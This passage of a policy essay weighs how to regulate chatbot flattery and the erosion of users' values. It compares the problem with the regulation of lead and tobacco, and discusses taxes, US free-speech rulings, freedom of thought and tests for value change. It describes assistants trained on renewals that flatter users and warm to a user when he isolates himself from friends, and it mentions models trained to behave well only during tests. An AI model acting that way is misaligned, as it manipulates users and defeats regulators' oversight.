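Here t is the tax per user per year, e is the harm to others, h is the harm to the user, and a is the share of h that the user already takes into account. The feature in the first section earned $10 a year for eight years and did $200 of harm in year eight, which comes to $17.49 a year when spread over the eight years at the same discount rate. If users foresaw none of that harm and nobody else suffered, the tax would be $17.49 and the company would drop the feature. If users foresaw half of it and still paid $10, the tax would be about $8.75 and the company would keep the feature, which is the right result because users would value it at more than the harm it does.

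The effect of a tax on a harmful product depends on what the state taxes. Cigarette taxes apply to the whole product, because every pack is harmful. A similar tax on every gallon of petrol would have given refiners no reason to remove the lead. The EPA instead, in effect, put a price on the lead itself. From 1982 to 1987, a refiner that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more, so each gram removed was worth money. *Policy Induced Technology Adoption* (Newell and Kerr, 2003) found evidence that this trading led refiners to adopt new technology more efficiently.

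A tax on time spent with a chatbot would be like the tax on every gallon. At five cents an hour, the company behind Jonas's companion chatbot would pay about $18 a year for his use, and the maker of an assistant would pay the same for a novelist who spends an hour a day revising a book. The tax would encourage companies to shorten conversations, but not to make them less flattering. Smokers pay more for every pack, but chatbot users on a flat subscription would not notice the cost of an extra hour.

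A tax on advertising revenue, which the economist Paul Romer proposed for social media in 2019, would reduce the reward for holding people's attention, but it would barely affect the company that sold Ruth her assistant. The more agreeable version brought in an extra $3.24 million a year, $2.16 million of it from advertisers. A 10% tax on advertising revenue would take only $216,000 of the extra money, so the company would keep the agreeable version. It could also avoid the tax by charging users more and showing fewer advertisements.

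Taxing the chatbot's harmful behaviour would be the nearest equivalent to pricing lead by the gram. A regulator could measure how often an assistant sides with users whom impartial judges consider in the wrong. If the agreeable version did so six percentage points more often than the old one, a tax of $1 million per point would cost the company $6 million a year, far more than the version earned. The regulator would still have to estimate the harm per point and stop companies from training their assistants to behave well only during tests. Such a tax would work sooner for flattery than for value erosion, because nobody knows which behaviour to measure for the latter.

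### How far the comparison holds

Doctors can detect lung cancer with an X-ray and lead with a blood test, but researchers have no agreed marker for changes in people's values. However, a blood test measures exposure to lead rather than lost intelligence, and the EPA set its first limits on lead before anyone had firmly linked the two at low levels of exposure. AI companies already have records of exposure in their users' conversations. These are harder to interpret than a blood test, because the number of hours someone spends talking to an AI doesn't show whether it flattered them or gave them honest criticism.

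Researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers, since more than half of American adults didn't smoke in 1965, but almost nobody was unexposed to lead. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level that would now prompt intervention. Needleman compared children who had more lead with children who had less. Bridbord and Hanson add that scientists could identify the effects of very low levels only after the phase-out had begun, because until then virtually every child had more than 10 micrograms. A regulation can therefore create the comparison group that earlier studies lacked. The shortage of people who don't use AI is a serious problem, but researchers have overcome a similar one before.

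Tobacco's addictiveness and lead's harm to intelligence were also once in dispute. In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee classified smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, partly because quitting never threatened a smoker's life. The Surgeon General called it addictive 24 years later, only after measurements of nicotine had improved and scientists had changed how they understood addiction. The lead industry argued that low levels were harmless and that lead poisoning was a disease of poverty, according to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*. The lack of an accepted test for value erosion in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that researchers will never have one.

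This reply is convincing for dependence and lost skill, which resemble addiction and lost intelligence fairly closely, but less so for values. Tobacco and lead companies denied that their products caused cancer or lowered intelligence, but they did not claim that either outcome was good. If a perfect test showed that a chatbot had made Jonas care less about friends who argue with him, he could accept the result and say he prefers his new values.

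Flattery is also harder to remove than lead was. Drivers never asked for lead, and refiners could replace it cheaply. Many chatbot users like being flattered, much as smokers want nicotine, so AI companies may resist changing their products as stubbornly as tobacco companies did.

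## Free speech and the power of the state to judge values

To tax flattery, officials would have to decide when a chatbot agrees with people too much. In the United States, companies would challenge such a tax under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They could use the same defence against most of the other mechanisms, including private lawsuits, because a court that orders a company to pay for its words is also using state power. In every country, someone would also have to decide whether a user's indifference to his old friends is damage or just a change of mind.

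### Is a chatbot's output speech?

No American appeal court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the output of an AI system. The best-known ruling is a May 2025 order by Anne Conway, the trial judge in *Garcia*, the suit against the maker of Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protects speech whether or not the speaker is human, according to Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025). Conway answered that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was not prepared to hold that they were.

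Her order was narrower than it sounds. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she added the words "at this stage". She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. That may be the better argument, because it doesn't depend on whether software has anything to express. The case settled before an appeal court could review her reasoning.

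Free speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE, a free speech group, argues that her order breaks with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, warns that if AI output isn't speech, the government may decide what AI is allowed to tell people. That argument is strong for output about elections or wars and weaker when a chatbot pleads with a lonely user to stay online, but a judge would need a principled way to separate the two.

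OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the widow who brought the suit disputes it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even if a court ruled that ChatGPT's output is speech, the states could still sue OpenAI over false statements about safety, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

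### Like counts and private accounts

Courts have ruled much more often on the design of social media. If a law applies because of what someone communicates, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. A law that applies regardless of the message faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonably close fit between the law and an important interest.

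California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. It also sets several defaults for minors' accounts. One default hid the number of likes on a post, and another made accounts private, so that only a minor's connections could see their posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on both defaults in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025).

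The court held that the rule on likes was probably unconstitutional. The rule let a platform show a minor a post but not its number of likes, so it depended on the message. California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The court upheld the rule on private accounts, which treated every message alike. It accepted as a matter of logic that teenagers who can't seek approval from a worldwide audience will spend less time on the apps. It didn't demand a trial showing that private accounts improve mental health, which is encouraging for legislators who have little evidence on long-term harm.

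Courts can still block rules on features. The trial court blocked SB 976's limits on notifications and its requirement that companies disclose each year how many minors use their services. California did not appeal either point. A law that made AI companies publish findings about their users' dependence could face a similar challenge. Confidential reports to a regulator might be easier to defend, though the public would learn less from them.

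Appeal courts mostly sided with the states in 2026. On 14 October the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously let Florida enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The law applies regardless of what people post, and the court said that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", as The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) reports. One judge had dissented when the same court provisionally allowed enforcement in November 2025, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face", according to AEI's *Restricting Minors Access to Social Media*.

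Other states won on narrower grounds. A day after the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to Georgia's law requiring parental consent for users under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had attacked the whole law without showing how it would apply across all the websites it covers. In March the Ninth Circuit criticised NetChoice for a similar failure and largely lifted an injunction against California's design code for children, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). Neither ruling means that every part of these laws is constitutional, and individual companies can bring new challenges with better evidence.

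### From feeds to flattery

In California, Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that a personalised feed expresses their own message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila (2026) rejected this argument on 5 August in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. Meta's software estimates how likely each user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines these estimates into a score. The judge concluded that such a feed merely reflects users' interests. A company that recommends cat videos, for example, is not expressing an opinion about cats, whereas a written rule against hate speech does express a moral judgement.

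In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' decisions to remove or demote posts as protected editorial judgement. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) ridicules the idea that a company speaks when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. The case it covers is now before the Ninth Circuit. Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts, regardless of the companies' rights.

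If Davila's reasoning is upheld and extended to chatbots, accidental manipulation would be easier to regulate than intended persuasion. The company behind Ruth's assistant rewarded whatever made people renew, and nobody there decided to tell her that the hospital had cheated her, so the assistant's flattery resembles the cat videos. A company that deliberately trained a chatbot to preach a philosophy would have a stronger defence, because it would have expressed a judgement. But the analogy may fail, because a feed arranges other people's posts while a chatbot composes new sentences, which many judges will regard as speech however the software came to produce them.

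Rules that ban a design because of its effects may also lead companies to remove lawful material to be safe, since they can't know in advance what will have those effects on whom. This makes broadly worded laws easier to challenge in court, although broad wording also makes them hard to evade. NetChoice is challenging an Arkansas law against designs that could "cause" a user to become addicted to social media, among other harms, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

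The table applies these distinctions to rules a state might write for chatbots. Its entries are predictions, since no court appears to have ruled on any of these rules.

| Possible rule | When it applies | How hard to defend |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of a minor's earlier conversations by default | Whatever the chatbot writes | Easiest |
| No training on renewals or time spent | Whatever the chatbot writes | Fairly easy |
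| No training on renewals for answers about personal problems | Only for one topic | Harder |
| No discouraging users from seeing friends | Only for one message | Hardest |

A ban on training with renewals would therefore be safer in court if it covered every subject, even though the danger is greatest in personal conversations. The ban on discouraging friendships most directly describes what happened to Jonas, but it is also the most likely to face strict scrutiny. Nearly all the recent rulings concern minors, and courts may reject a rule for adults that they would accept for teenagers, because adults have a stronger claim to choose what they read and have no parent who can switch a restriction off for them.

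### Freedom of thought

American law protects people's minds mainly against the government. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home, partly because it found that the state has no business controlling a person's private thoughts. That reasoning does not require the state to protect people's thoughts from companies.

International human rights law gives more support for protecting people's values and judgement. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights all protect freedom of thought separately from freedom of expression. States may restrict what people say to protect others, but lawyers generally regard freedom of thought as absolute. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations expert on freedom of religion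 or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes freedom from "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts. The Council of Europe's governments had warned in 2019 that personalised, subconscious persuasion by algorithms could weaken people's ability to form opinions independently.

The European Court of Human Rights has already distinguished legitimate persuasion from improper pressure in cases about religion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it ruled for a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted of trying to convert a neighbour, because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means, such as pressure on someone in distress. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), the court allowed Greece to punish air force officers for trying to convert men under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians. The officers preached the same religion to both groups, but the civilians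 could walk away more easily than the men under their command.

These cases offer a way to regulate a chatbot's influence without judging its message, but they don't give Jonas a claim against its maker. The treaties bind states, so a person can usually complain only that the state failed to protect them. Courts have rarely decided a case on freedom of thought alone. An absolute right like this one also has to be narrow, because judges can't weigh it against other interests. If every unnoticed influence violated it, advertising and much of education would be unlawful.

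The right to freedom of thought may be more useful for interpreting existing laws. The Digital Services Act requires very large services to assess risks to fundamental rights. Its list of rights is open-ended, so the Commission could ask OpenAI to include freedom of thought in its assessment of ChatGPT. EU courts also read legislation in light of the Charter, which might favour a wider reading of "significant harm" in the ban on manipulation.

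### Three tests for value erosion

A court or regulator that wanted to protect people's values would still need to distinguish the erosion of values from ordinary change. People acquire new values from arguments, friends, illness, parenthood and work, and would be worse off if they couldn't. A court would have to decide, for example, which of the two happened to Jonas, who used to value friends who argued with him but, after 18 months with his chatbot, no longer minds losing them.

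The first test is whether his earlier self would object. Jonas would have been dismayed, so the change counts as erosion. A practical advantage is that the baseline survey described earlier would record the answer. But the test protects bad values as firmly as good ones. A man who grew up despising foreigners might have objected just as strongly to the friendship that later changed his mind. The result also depends on which earlier self is consulted, because Jonas in month 17 would hardly object to becoming Jonas in month 18. Gradual change could pass every monthly check and still produce a result he would have hated at the start.

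If we ask whether Jonas's later self endorses the change, we get the opposite answer. Suppose someone shows Jonas the logs, including the pattern of warmer messages on evenings when he stayed in, and explains how the company trained the chatbot. He reads it all and says he prefers his quiet life. By this standard, he has simply changed his mind. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar standard in 1979, calling a desire rational if it survives repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

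The trouble is that Jonas judges the evidence with values the chatbot helped to form. It would help to ask him again after two months without the chatbot, when the effect of its daily reassurance has worn off. If he still preferred his new life, it would be much harder to insist that something had gone wrong.

Under a test based on process, erosion occurs when the chatbot bypasses Jonas's reasoning. The chatbot did so, because it never argued that disagreement is bad for friendship but instead agreed with his complaints and was kindest when he stayed in. Taken literally, however, the test covers far too much. If Jonas had moved in with a partner who hates quarrels, he might have lost his taste for them without being given a single reason, and few people would want a regulator to intervene.

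The philosopher John Christman suggests a better version of the endorsement test, based on whether a person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to how it was working. Jonas knows that his partner dislikes rows and doesn't mind that this affects him, but he might well object to a company's software being warmest whenever he cancelled plans. He could even be glad of his new values and resent how he got them, which the endorsement test would miss if it covered only the result.

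| How Jonas stopped minding | Would his earlier self object? | Does he endorse the result? | Did it bypass his reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flattered him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He fell in love with someone who hates rows | Yes | Yes | Partly, but he knows and accepts it |
| A friend persuaded him that the others treated him badly | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last column distinguishes the chatbot from the partner and the friend. It is also the one an investigator can fill in from the company's records, with little need to decide how much anyone ought to value an argument. The other two tests are better used as warnings. If thousands of users had lost values they once marked as important, for example, it would be worth examining how the product was trained.

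No test would be reliable enough to judge individuals. Suppose 1,000 users each give up an important value over three years, 100 of them because of manipulation, and a test correctly classifies 80% of the manipulated users and 80% of the rest. It would flag 80 manipulated users and 180 people who had changed their minds in ordinary ways, so more than two thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. A study that compares users of a feature with a holdout group that doesn't have it avoids this problem, because ordinary changes of mind should be about equally common in both groups. It could show that the feature caused roughly 100 extra changes without labelling anyone's new values as defective.

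### Whose values would officials protect?

The liberal objection is that a state with the power to punish value erosion will treat any abandonment of the values it favours as erosion. Officials might disagree, for example, over whether to worry about users losing their religious faith or finding one. Jonas is also an adult who says he is content, and a regulator who takes away the chatbot he chose is replacing his judgement about how to spend his evenings with its own.

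China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a chatbot isolates people. Officials choose which values to test for, so a country that builds a testing system to protect users has most of what it needs to enforce official values, and vice versa.

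The state's power to judge values can be abused in democracies too. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some of their chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might break the state's consumer protection law, the same type of law that other states now use against sycophancy. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the litigation over feeds, thinks that only some of developers' choices are expressive. But she told a panel recorded by NetCaucus (2026) that officials who want to control which viewpoints people see are probably the largest First Amendment danger in regulating AI.

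The best reply is that law can protect how people form values without choosing the values. Courts already do this with wills. If a carer isolates a dying man and pressures him into leaving her his house, a judge can set the will aside without deciding whether she deserved the house more than his daughter. Election law bans bribery without deciding who should win. A ban on rewarding chatbots in training when users renew their subscriptions, or a duty to disclose what behaviour a company rewards in its chatbots, would similarly apply whether users became more religious or less.

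Officials could check their own neutrality by asking whether they would still object if the outcome were reversed. Suppose a chatbot used the same hidden timing to make Jonas see his friends more often. A rule about process would treat this as manipulation too, and an official who objected only to the version that keeps him at home would be enforcing a view about friendship. The European Commission's guidelines don't fully pass this check, because they allow the stop-smoking chatbot's subliminal techniques on the grounds that the result is good. Most people would probably agree with that judgement, but a strictly neutral rule could not allow the techniques unless users consented first.

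The reply is not completely neutral either. It depends on the view that people should be able to understand and question what influences them, and some communities value obedience or tradition more. A state can hold that view and still leave people free to join such communities, which it couldn't do if it enforced a list of approved values.

A rule that protects the process would also miss some losses, because they involve no manipulation. A company could train its chatbot honestly, explain how it works and remove the flattery, and Jonas might still prefer it to his friends because it is never busy. His earlier self would be just as dismayed. But the company would not have broken the rule, so officials would have to leave him alone.
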